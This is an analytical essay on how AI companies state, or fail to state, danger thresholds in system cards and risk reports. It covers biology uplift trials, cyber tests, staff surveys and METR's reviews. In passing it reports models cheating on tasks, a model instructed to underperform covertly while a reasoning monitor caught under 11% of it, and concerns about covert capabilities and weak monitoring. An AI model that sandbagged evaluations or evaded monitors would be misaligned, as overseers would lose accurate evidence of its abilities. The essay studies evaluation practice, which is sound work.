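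A stated danger line, such as 20 hours, lets readers judge whether a flaw in the test matters. METR counted runs in which the model cheated as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the time horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes, and removing seven faulty tasks would have raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Both are far below 20 hours, so neither choice affects the conclusion. Readers can't do the same check on o3's CTF score because OpenAI's card doesn't state what score would indicate danger.

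METR's number might only partly satisfy a critic, because METR said that 20 hours is not enough for catastrophe but did not say what would be. The projection ran only to April 2026 and assumed no sudden break in the trend. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI that it could not verify, such as that OpenAI had not trained the model in a way that would make the results misleading. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) cites OpenAI's answers to METR's new "assurance checklist" as a reason for more confidence in the GPT-5 results.

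### The thresholds OpenAI now publishes

The GPT-5 card included one of the indicative thresholds that OpenAI had left out of its framework. For TroubleshootingBench, a set of questions about errors in unpublished laboratory protocols, the threshold was 36.4%, the score of an 80th-percentile expert among 12 PhD scientists.

By September 2026 OpenAI was publishing much more. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a threshold for High on every biology test. The adjusted score counts each refusal as a correct answer, so that refusals aren't mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

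| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra | Astra, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra was above the line on three of the four, and OpenAI treated it as High.

o3 scored below the same thresholds on two tests, 54% on ProtocolQA and 80% on tacit knowledge. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that supplied the virology questions, later measured o3 at 42% on a harder version of that test, above the 31% threshold. If OpenAI was already using these thresholds in April 2025, o3 had fallen short of at least two of the four, and the company had a respectable reason for its verdict that it could have stated in a few lines.

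Three of the four thresholds are supposed to be the score of an 80th-percentile expert, but the one for tacit knowledge is the consensus score. OpenAI doesn't explain why it uses a higher bar for that test, on which an 80th-percentile expert gets 63%, a score every version of o3 had beaten. The 54% threshold for ProtocolQA is labeled the 80th percentile in the Astra card, but the o3 and GPT-5 cards gave 54% as the experts' consensus score. At least one of those labels is presumably a mistake. OpenAI also doesn't say how many of the four thresholds a model has to cross. Three was enough for Astra, but it's unclear whether two would have been.

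For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of biological design and published a threshold for each. Astra came closest on a test of predicting which altered virus shells will assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI said it had found three of the four thresholds difficult to set and had relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. An expert might well think 0.600 is wrong, but can now dispute a specific number.

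A threshold can rule out danger only if the model performs as well as it can on the test. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform and hide it. On a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, and a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Because this test measured what Astra can do when instructed to underperform, it is not evidence that Astra held back on the biology tests.

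OpenAI still defines its cybersecurity thresholds in words, not scores. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as High in this area, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. OpenAI has since retired the CTF challenges because models had saturated them. The o3, GPT-5 and Astra cards do not give the professional-level score that would have meant High.

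Astra then became the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI defines that as building working exploits for unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The card gives no score for either condition, but that matters less here because OpenAI came close to testing these abilities directly. Its experts gave Astra a goal and some standard tools, then let it work alone. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, needed another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release, and took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The definition still left room for judgement, because OpenAI didn't say how many systems count as "many". Irregular, an outside security lab, also saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware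 but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The old pattern is easiest to see in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put all three of that family's models below High, and OpenAI reached the same verdict on Astra two months later. One test uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41. OpenAI wrote that this was "below our indicative threshold for High capability" but did not give the threshold. It must be above 78.05%, so Astra was at most nine bugs short of it. OpenAI mentioned no threshold for the other four self-improvement tests.

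## Thresholds printed without their meaning in the Claude 4 card

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, a month after OpenAI's o3 card, has the opposite problem. It gives a threshold next to the scores for most of its biology tests, but it often doesn't make clear what follows when a model crosses one.

Anthropic deserves credit for the extra detail in the Claude 4 card. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, compared the biology testing of eight companies. They counted ten biology tests for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had given no clear danger threshold for any single test. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, reached a similar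 view in July 2025. It described Anthropic's biology reporting as highly detailed and that of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as moderately detailed. By its count, Anthropic devoted 36 pages to dangerous capabilities, OpenAI 16 and Google DeepMind 8.

### Ten biology tests

Anthropic divided its tests into rule-out and rule-in evaluations, and most were meant to rule out a danger. The table lists all ten biology tests. ASL-3 here concerns helping people with basic technical training, and ASL-4 concerns helping state weapons programmes.

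| Test | Level | Threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial in planning to acquire a bioweapon | ASL-3 | 2.8× or less is acceptable, 5× or more is a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Conversations with biosecurity experts | ASL-3 | None, the experts give a judgement | Substantially more risk in parts of the process | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |
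| Two long virology tasks | ASL-3 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | ASL-3 | 22.1%, the expert average | Above | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge, 33 questions | ASL-3 | Match or beat experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |
| LAB-Bench, four sets of questions | ASL-3 | Human level on all four | Three of four | Close on three |
| Evading DNA screening | Not stated | One design that evades several screening methods and also assembles properly | Not reached | Not reached |
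| Creative biology | ASL-4 | None, but a score near Sonnet 3.7's 41% is weak evidence of safety | 45% | 37% |
| Six computational biology tasks | ASL-4 | A lower and an upper bound for each | Clearly under the lower bound on four | Clearly under the lower bound on four |
| Conversations with a bioengineering expert | ASL-4 | None, the expert gives a judgement | Unlikely to help experts to a concerning degree | No finding given |

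Anthropic also kept some thresholds and results secret because it considered them sensitive, and shared them only with its outside testers.

Some of these thresholds are easy to understand. In the DNA test, for example, the model has to get a working virus design past companies that make DNA to order, which screen for dangerous sequences. Every model could produce designs that assembled or designs that evaded screening, but none produced a design that did both.

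The virology tasks come close to what critics had been asking for, with a rule-out line, a rule-in line and a middle zone that calls for more testing. But Opus 4 scored 83% on one of the two tasks, above the 80% rule-in line, and Anthropic still wrote that it had not determined whether the model had reached the ASL-3 capability threshold. Anthropic doesn't explain why in the card. Perhaps both tasks had to exceed 80%, or other tests had to agree.

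The LAB-Bench threshold is odd in a different way. Opus 4 matched or beat humans on laboratory protocols, DNA sequences and cloning, and stayed under the threshold only because it was bad at interpreting scientific figures. It isn't obvious why that weakness would make a model safe, since the person using it can look at the figure. (Anthropic had already stopped relying on this test to rule out danger in the Sonnet 3.7 card.)

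### Why Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4

Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution, so its more contested conclusion was that Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern" for ASL-3.

Zach Stein-Perlman objected on AI Lab Watch that Anthropic never explained how it reached this conclusion. It mostly didn't say what its thresholds meant or which tests the conclusion depended on. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still be dangerous.

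The virology tasks support his complaint. Anthropic wanted to rule out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, which required scores below 50% on these tasks, but the model scored 55% and 63.5%. Anthropic then wrote that the model was below the rule-in threshold, which is true but a much weaker claim than ruling ASL-3 out. Anthropic's own rule called for additional evaluation when scores fell between the two thresholds.

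Anthropic did have other evidence. Participants in the uplift trial scored 42% with Sonnet 4's help, below the 70% needed to reach the 2.8× threshold. Experts from the consultancy Deloitte found Sonnet 4 about as capable as Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already released under ASL-2. These results make a decent case for the verdict, although the comparison with Sonnet 3.7 depends on how strong the earlier case for that model was. Anthropic also disclosed that it had run the uplift trial on an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. It planned more testing but didn't expect the results to change its decision.

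Readers have to infer this case, and Anthropic confirmed part of it only later, in its February 2026 *Risk Report*. The report explains that the company reserves its expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier, where it needs a closer look to choose between ASL-2 and ASL-3. Sonnet 4 fits that description, so the choice for that model probably depended on the uplift trial.

The same document gives 80% as the ASL-3 threshold for the virology tasks and doesn't mention the 50% line. This omission makes it harder to interpret the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, a later and smaller model that Anthropic also kept under ASL-2. Haiku 4.5 scored 76% on one of the tasks, which is just below 80% but far above the 50% line, if Anthropic still uses that line to rule out the danger.

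Anthropic explained its thresholds better for its tests of AI research ability. It called one set of six research tasks load-bearing, though it didn't say how many a model would have to pass. For another set, it committed in advance to a threshold of 0.6. A lower score would rule out the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job, and a higher one would lead to closer scrutiny. Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365, so readers can check that the results support the conclusion. Anthropic could have written a similar explanation for Sonnet 4 and biology.

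### A danger line at 125%

In the uplift trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only the internet, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic divided each assisted score by the control score to get the uplift.

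The danger line was an uplift of 5×. Five times 25% is 125%.

If scores can't go above 100%, the largest possible uplift in this trial was 4×. Even if every participant with access to Claude had written a perfect plan, the result would have fallen short of what Anthropic called significant additional risk. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out the same problem in *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* (2025).

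The difficulty comes from using a ratio. If the control group had scored 10%, assisted plans averaging 50% would have reached 5×. If it had scored 20%, only perfect plans would have reached 5×, and above 20% no score could. So a model that raises scores from 10% to 50% counts as more dangerous than one that raises them from 25% to 100%, even though the second group ends up with much better plans.

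Anthropic also gave an alternative danger threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but did not define the term. If raw uplift means the assisted score minus the control score, participants would have needed to score 105%. Ho and Berg suggested dividing that difference by the assisted score, but this doesn't help either, because a result of 0.8 then means the assisted score is exactly 5× the control score.

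Ho and Berg allowed that the 125% threshold might make sense, since the card doesn't give the range of possible scores and the scale could continue past 100%. They accepted that publishing the grading rubric might help someone build a weapon, but doubted that safety concerns could explain every omission. They gave the score range as an example of a detail that seems harmless to publish.

Anthropic's later comments cleared up only some of this. Under Mowshowitz's post, a commenter who appears to work at Anthropic replied that the company measures uplift in several ways and knew this metric was "a bit weird in the way it caps out". That suggests the scale does have a maximum, in which case no result could have reached 5×. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) describes the trial again and calls such trials imperfect proxies for the real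 world, but gives neither the score range nor a threshold. The 2026 risk report lists 2.8× as the "ASL-3 threshold" in its table of results and leaves out the 5× figure.

Anthropic wrote in the original card that it took the figures from its threat analysis and, to be conservative, adopted "a similar uplift threshold" for the written trial, even though writing a plan is a much weaker test than carrying one out. A fivefold increase makes good sense for a small probability, such as a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 in the chance that an attack succeeds, but much less sense for a graded plan on which people already get 25% without help. My best reading is that Anthropic carried the 5× over from one setting to the other without adjusting it, but it hasn't confirmed this.

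The unreachable threshold probably didn't affect the verdicts, because Anthropic was trying to rule danger out, which required only the 2.8× threshold, and that corresponds to a reachable 70%. But Anthropic didn't apply the 2.8× threshold strictly. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53× was below it, yet Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3.

That caution was sensible with so few participants. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4 would have reached 2.8×. Sonnet 4 would have reached it at a control average of 15%. Anthropic reported the control score as 25% ± 13%, without explaining the ±. If it is a margin of error on the average, even 15% is within the range.

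The threshold Anthropic actually used was therefore somewhere between Sonnet 4's 1.70×, which it accepted, and Opus 4's 2.53×, which it didn't, but nobody outside the company can tell where.

The practical meaning of a 63% score is also unclear. Anthropic reported that all participants, including those who had Opus 4, hit "critical failures". A plan can apparently earn most of the marks and still contain a mistake serious enough to make it fail.

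### Beating the experts on 27 of 33 questions

AI Lab Watch called two of the biology thresholds "absurd," those for the uplift trial and the bioweapons knowledge questions. Stein-Perlman didn't explain why in the post, but the problem with the knowledge questions is easy to see from how the test works.

Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons, and people with different levels of training answered them in 2024. The most qualified group had PhDs in relevant fields. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it matches or beats the experts on more than 80% of the questions, which means at least 27.

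Another PhD expert of the same standard should do better than the existing experts on about half the questions, or 16 or 17 of them. If each question were a coin flip, the chance of winning 27 or more would be about 1 in 6,000. Ties count in the model's favour, so the real chance would be somewhat higher. A typical weapons expert would therefore score far below the danger line despite being able to help a novice.

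Both Claude models beat the experts on 17 questions, about as many as the imaginary expert would. Anthropic described this as "well below the threshold of concern". This is little reassurance because a dangerous model could easily fall short of the 27-question threshold too.

Anthropic may have set the threshold high because knowledge alone isn't enough to build a weapon, but it didn't give that reason. It also warned that human grading made the test's scores unreliable. The older Sonnet 3.7 had scored 18, one more than Opus 4. The test probably had little influence on the verdict, and Anthropic could have stated that in the card too.

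### Hacking tests without a pass mark

Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for hacking ability at any safety level, and the company said cybersecurity needed "ongoing assessment" instead. It concluded that neither model had catastrophically risky cyber capabilities.

Anthropic treated tests of two kinds of network attack as its key indicators of catastrophic risk, but did not say what result on either would have changed its conclusion.

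One indicator was a set of four capture-the-flag challenges in which the model has to break into several connected machines. Opus 4 solved the one easy challenge and one of the three medium ones. Sonnet 4 solved only the easy one, and Sonnet 3.7 had solved none. Anthropic wrote that these challenges mirror real networks, "making any success significant", yet it described Opus 4's improvement to two successes as within expectations. A success can be significant without being catastrophic, but it is unclear whether solving three challenges, or all four, would have been catastrophic.

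The other indicator was a set of three cyber ranges, each with 25 to 50 machines. The model attacked them using software, developed with Carnegie Mellon University, that helps it coordinate a long operation. Anthropic considered this its most realistic test of autonomous hacking but published no scores, reporting only that Opus 4 did generally better than Sonnet 3.7 on all three. As AI Lab Watch pointed out, Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three, so Opus 4's performance must have been high. Anthropic didn't test Sonnet 4 on the ranges, which left the four network challenges as the only key indicator for that model.

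Anthropic also ran nine challenges that involve exploiting insecure software on a remote server. It called them effective for ruling out risk, because a model without these skills is unlikely to run attacks alone or help experts much. It added that "consistent success" was probably the minimum for meaningful help. Opus 4 solved five of the nine and Sonnet 4 solved three. Opus 4's score shows neither a lack of skill nor consistent success, and Anthropic gave no number separating the two. Anthropic may still have been right about the danger, since four of Opus 4's five successes were on easy challenges and the model solved neither of the hard ones.

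## Anthropic tests that saturated and the judgements that replaced them

Anthropic treats its rule-out tests as able to show that a model's abilities are below a certain level, but not how far above it they are. In the November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic explained that passing a rule-out test doesn't mean a model is dangerous, only that the test can no longer rule the danger out.

When a test saturates, the company can drop it and rely on the remaining evidence, build a harder one, or ask people for their judgement. A harder test is usually the best replacement, but it is slow and expensive to make. For example, measuring how well humans do on a two-week research task means paying skilled researchers to spend two weeks on it. Judgement is quicker and can cover abilities that no test measures, but it also needs a criterion. A statement that staff think the model is fine doesn't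 specify how many of them think so or how sure they are.

### A retired test that stayed in the cards

In its February 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic retired its selection from LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology. AI Lab Watch quotes the company as saying that the test was saturated and no longer "a valid rule-out evaluation". Three months later, in the Claude 4 card, Anthropic didn't mention this and reported only that its new models were below the threshold.

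That was true, but only because Opus 4 was bad at reading figures. Anyone who read only the newer card would have counted the result as evidence of safety, though Anthropic had already decided that it wasn't. The Opus 4.5 card used the same threshold, and that model also beat humans on everything except the figures. By then the result hardly mattered, since Anthropic was applying ASL-3 safeguards anyway.

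Anthropic also concluded that Sonnet 3.7 could not do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Under its policy, that finding was enough to rule out both thresholds for automating AI research. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch thought the evidence was weak. On a selection of AI research tasks, Anthropic gave no threshold for danger below a 100% baseline, which is roughly the level of a human expert, and METR had gotten a much higher score from an older Claude model. Only one test had a threshold that Anthropic connected to danger, and Stein-Perlman thought it was too high for a test that gives the model a single attempt.

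Anthropic had planned to count a task as passed if any of ten attempts worked, reasoning that a model with a one-in-ten success rate could easily be improved. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagreed with him about using one attempt.

### Opus 4.5 reaches the research thresholds

Nine months after Sonnet 3.7, the tests of research ability were also saturating. The relevant threshold was AI R&D-4, which a model reaches if it can do the entire job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. In the table of automated tests, every row concerns AI R&D-4 except the last, which concerns the lower threshold for two-to-eight-hour software tasks.

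| Test | Threshold | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100× | 252× at best, average also above 100× |
| Forecasting a time series (lower error is better) | 5.8 easy, 5.3 hard | 5.66 easy, 5.71 hard |
| Improving a weaker model's play in a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 at best, average below 0.9 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 16.5× |
| Training a four-legged robot | 12 | 19.5 and 19.2 on two versions |
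| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of test cases | 93.7% of basic cases, 69.4% of complex ones |
| Self-contained research tasks | 0.6 | 0.604 |
| 45 software fixes of more than an hour each | More than 50% | 21 of 45 |

Opus 4 had scored only 0.355 on the self-contained research tasks in May, and Opus 4.5 now scored just above the threshold for closer scrutiny.

Anthropic admitted that the first six tests were saturated or close to it, and "no longer useful as rule-out evidence". It also said the model had "just barely reached" the thresholds. This fairly describes a result of 0.604, but not a training speed-up four times the threshold.

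Anthropic described its first six tests as harder than the software fixes, yet Opus 4.5 crossed most of the thresholds on those six and missed the one for the fixes. Perhaps the tests measure different skills. Either way, two more fixes would have put the model over the threshold, so the miss is weak evidence that it lacked the ability.

### Eight votes out of eighteen

With its benchmarks mostly saturated, Anthropic surveyed its staff. Eighteen employees, most of them among the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding tool Claude Code, each spent more than two hours trying Opus 4.5 on their own research tasks. Anthropic's rule was that it would count the survey as ruling out AI R&D-4 if fewer than half of the participants believed the model could completely replace a junior researcher and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below 3×.

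Because the cutoff was under half of the 18 people surveyed, as many as eight of those who knew the model best could have said it was able to do a junior colleague's entire job, and the survey would still have counted as evidence that it couldn't.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected to this soon after the release. He thought that if even a quarter of the staff (here, four or five people) said yes, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that the model had crossed the threshold. He wanted a lower limit, the exact wording of the questions, and participants who had used the model for more than a week or two. The last request seems particularly sensible, because Anthropic argued that Opus 4.5 would fail to stay coherent and productive over several weeks, and nobody can observe that in a short trial.

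None of the 18 said that the model had crossed the threshold, so a much stricter rule would have given the same verdict. Two did call it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. The median estimate of the productivity improvement was 100%, or 2×, which was well under the limit, but the mean was 220%, or 3.2×, which would have broken a rule based on the mean. A median is a reasonable choice when a few people give very high numbers, though those few could be the ones who have worked out how to use the model well. Anthropic warned that the survey was new and that both the questions and the limits would probably change.

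Greenblatt agreed with all of Anthropic's verdicts on Opus 4.5. He thought the model was very likely below the thresholds for research and biology, and that it didn't pose a catastrophic hacking risk. But he said he would have been much less sure from the card alone. His confidence came largely from other sources, such as METR's measurements of how long a task the model could complete, and an assumption that Opus 4.5 wasn't a huge leap from earlier models. He still thought Anthropic was probably doing a better job than other companies.

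### Hacking and biology in the same card

Greenblatt found that most of the hacking tests were saturated, and that Anthropic gave no threshold and no argument for its conclusion that Opus 4.5 lacked catastrophic abilities. Anthropic did explain that its policy has no threshold for hacking because it wasn't sure a single cyberattack could cause a catastrophe, meaning hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. That is a reason to avoid a formal commitment, but Anthropic still reached a conclusion about Opus 4.5 and could have said what result would have changed it.

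Opus 4.5 solved 82% of a set of public hacking challenges, compared with 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also reported the first unassisted success by any Claude model on its network challenges, but did not explain how this fits with the two successes it had reported for Opus 4. It called the improvement "within expectation", as it had in May. Greenblatt suggested that Anthropic either name a threshold or openly stop making a judgement and offer a guess instead.

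In biology, the question was whether Opus 4.5 could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, a threshold called CBRN-4. Greenblatt thought the negative verdict depended mostly on one uplift trial, in which people with PhDs wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic had named two warning signs in advance: participants with Claude scoring more than twice as high as those with only the internet, and the Claude group averaging fewer than 4.5 of a possible 18 critical failures.

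The group with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8 critical failures and scored 66.8%, 1.97 times the control score. The control score must therefore have been about 34%, and one more percentage point would have brought the Claude group to 2×. In the earlier trial with Opus 4, people had two days instead of four, and the control group scored about 27%. The extra time thus raised the score needed for a 2× result from about 55% to about 68%.

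Anthropic called its warning signs highly conservative because even one critical failure would probably ruin the protocol. That is a good argument, and it suggests that a model could go well past 2× without being dangerous. But Anthropic didn't say what result would indicate danger.

Other biology tests were also becoming less useful. Anthropic reasoned that a model unable to speed up experts at basic data analysis was unlikely to reach CBRN-4, but Opus 4.5 scored 73% on a set of such tasks, compared with 62% for PhDs. An outside expert found some of the model's ideas for enhanced biological threats credible, which had not happened with earlier models. Anthropic wrote that ruling out CBRN-4 was "less clear" than it would like, and that it had a limited understanding of what a state programme would need. Elsewhere in the same card, though, it judged current models to be "significantly far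 away" from the threshold.

### The survey for Opus 4.6

Anthropic's policy required it to argue, once a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, that the model was well enough aligned or monitored to be safe. To avoid hard decisions about the threshold, it promised in the Opus 4.5 card to write such an argument, called a sabotage risk report, for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It therefore no longer expected to rely on its tests for the threshold.

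Anthropic published a sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but the staff survey became more important. The company's general Risk Report that month included a section on automated research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic based its case in that section mainly on a new survey of 16 employees.

The new survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. This was more cautious than asking only about the model as it stood. But the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was zero. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%.

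Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also worried that following up only with those who gave alarming answers could bias the result, though it saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

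The criterion was also too narrow. If AI did all the coding, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while humans chose the overall direction, this wouldn't be full automation, so every employee could truthfully answer "unlikely". METR pointed out that this arrangement could still speed up AI progress enormously, and that such a speed-up was part of what Anthropic was worried about.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons similar to Greenblatt's. It had its own test results, and Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. METR called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion without other evidence.

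METR expected Anthropic to correct the description of the participant who hadn't answered, and dropped that objection from an updated version of its review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz likewise thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that the company's process was "breaking down". He didn't expect the process to reliably produce the right answer for Opus 5.

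### Comparison with a stronger model

Anthropic's later cards relied heavily on comparisons with its other models. In May 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. In July, it wrote that Opus 5 was "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk.

This argument is sound if the assessment of the stronger model was good, and it saves a lot of repeated testing. But any mistake in that assessment carries over to every weaker model that relies on it. A model that is weaker "overall" can also still be stronger in biology. Anthropic had seen something similar while training Opus 4.5, when some versions did better on weapons tests and others on hacking or autonomy.

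The stronger models therefore needed a proper assessment, and Anthropic set out its case in its August 2026 Risk Report. By then, its clearest evaluations no longer registered improvements, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic instead cited the speed of its own research, which it said Claude had increased significantly but not yet doubled.

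Anthropic had also changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from AI that could "significantly help" threat actors to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic said its models may give threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Such a model seems unlikely to have stayed clearly below the old one. The new wording may well describe the danger better, but a reader comparing two Anthropic verdicts now has to check which threshold each one used.

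### METR's autumn reviews

The August report also covered misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They thought that "low" was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

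So the verdict again depended on the models lacking an ability, though a different one. Anthropic now claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", and listed as a limitation that it might be underestimating these capabilities.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk had it existed. A method that would produce a "low" rating either way provides almost no evidence that the risk is low. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

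Ajeya Cotra had made a broader version of this complaint in September, writing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies don't make standardised claims about risk "that can be cleanly verified or falsified". She added that better reporting alone wouldn't fix the problem, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control.

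The October review was fairly light. The researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could again have vetoed publication. Anthropic changed these terms for later work, announcing on 15 October that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and that it could not veto publication of their risk analysis (Akinai, 2026, *Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-like internal access*, a Japanese news article). METR takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it model access and free usage.

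On 5 November, METR published two assessments based on greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, and it thought the August report had understated how much AI was speeding up the work.

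The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

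In October the critic Nathan Calvin objected that version 3 of Anthropic's safety policy had abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the policy changes were necessary for flexibility (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Some flexibility is hard to avoid when a threshold of 0.6 can go from comfortable to useless in six months. But outsiders can't check evidence that Anthropic has redacted, as they can a score against a fixed threshold.

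## Undisclosed warning levels in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cards

Google DeepMind, the part of Google that builds the Gemini models, compares each new model's results with internal thresholds but keeps the numbers private. In spring 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its early warning level for cyberattacks but not the dangerous level, and it didn't give a score for either level. Much of the public criticism at the time was instead about Google releasing the model without a safety report.

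### A late card, then a thin one

Google published its safety information about Gemini 2.5 Pro in stages.

| Date in 2025 | What Google published | What it disclosed about dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | The model, without a card | Nothing |
| 16 April | A six-page card | One bullet point naming the tests, no results |
| 9 May | A 17-page card | Results in four areas, a verdict on each critical level, and the cyber alert |
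| June | An updated card and a long technical report | Newer results, the number of attempts, outside testing, and a partial description of one alert threshold |

In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote on 9 April that the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to break promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

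A week later, Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which it promised that a report on dangerous capability tests was "coming soon". Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". Two other AI policy specialists, Peter Wildeford and Thomas Woodside, made similar complaints. Google called the claim that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said it would publish a fuller technical report once the final version of the model family was available to everyone.

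The complaint continued after Google published fuller reports. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to count a model as deployed from the day the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to disclose which outside bodies test each model and when. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the testers of Gemini 2.5 had included UK AISI.

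These requests are reasonable, but Google could grant all of them without publishing a single threshold. Companies could also keep the White House pledge without publishing one. As Nolan and Kahn quote it, they promised to report the safety evaluations they had conducted, but not what result would have worried them.

Bankston also suspected that Google had released the model before finishing its safety tests. The evidence is mixed. Google's statement to Fortune mentioned "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", but its cards list dangerous capability tests separately from both. The April card included the dangerous capability tests in a list of evaluations held "prior to release". The May card has nearly the same list without those words, though the omission may not mean anything. In May, Google wrote that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident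 that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to be dangerous. This seemingly strange way to clear a new model follows from how Google's alert thresholds work.

### How an alert threshold works

In the May card, Google sets each alert threshold "significantly below" the matching critical capability level, so that a warning comes while there is still time to act. Google assumes that if a model stays under the alert threshold, no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level.

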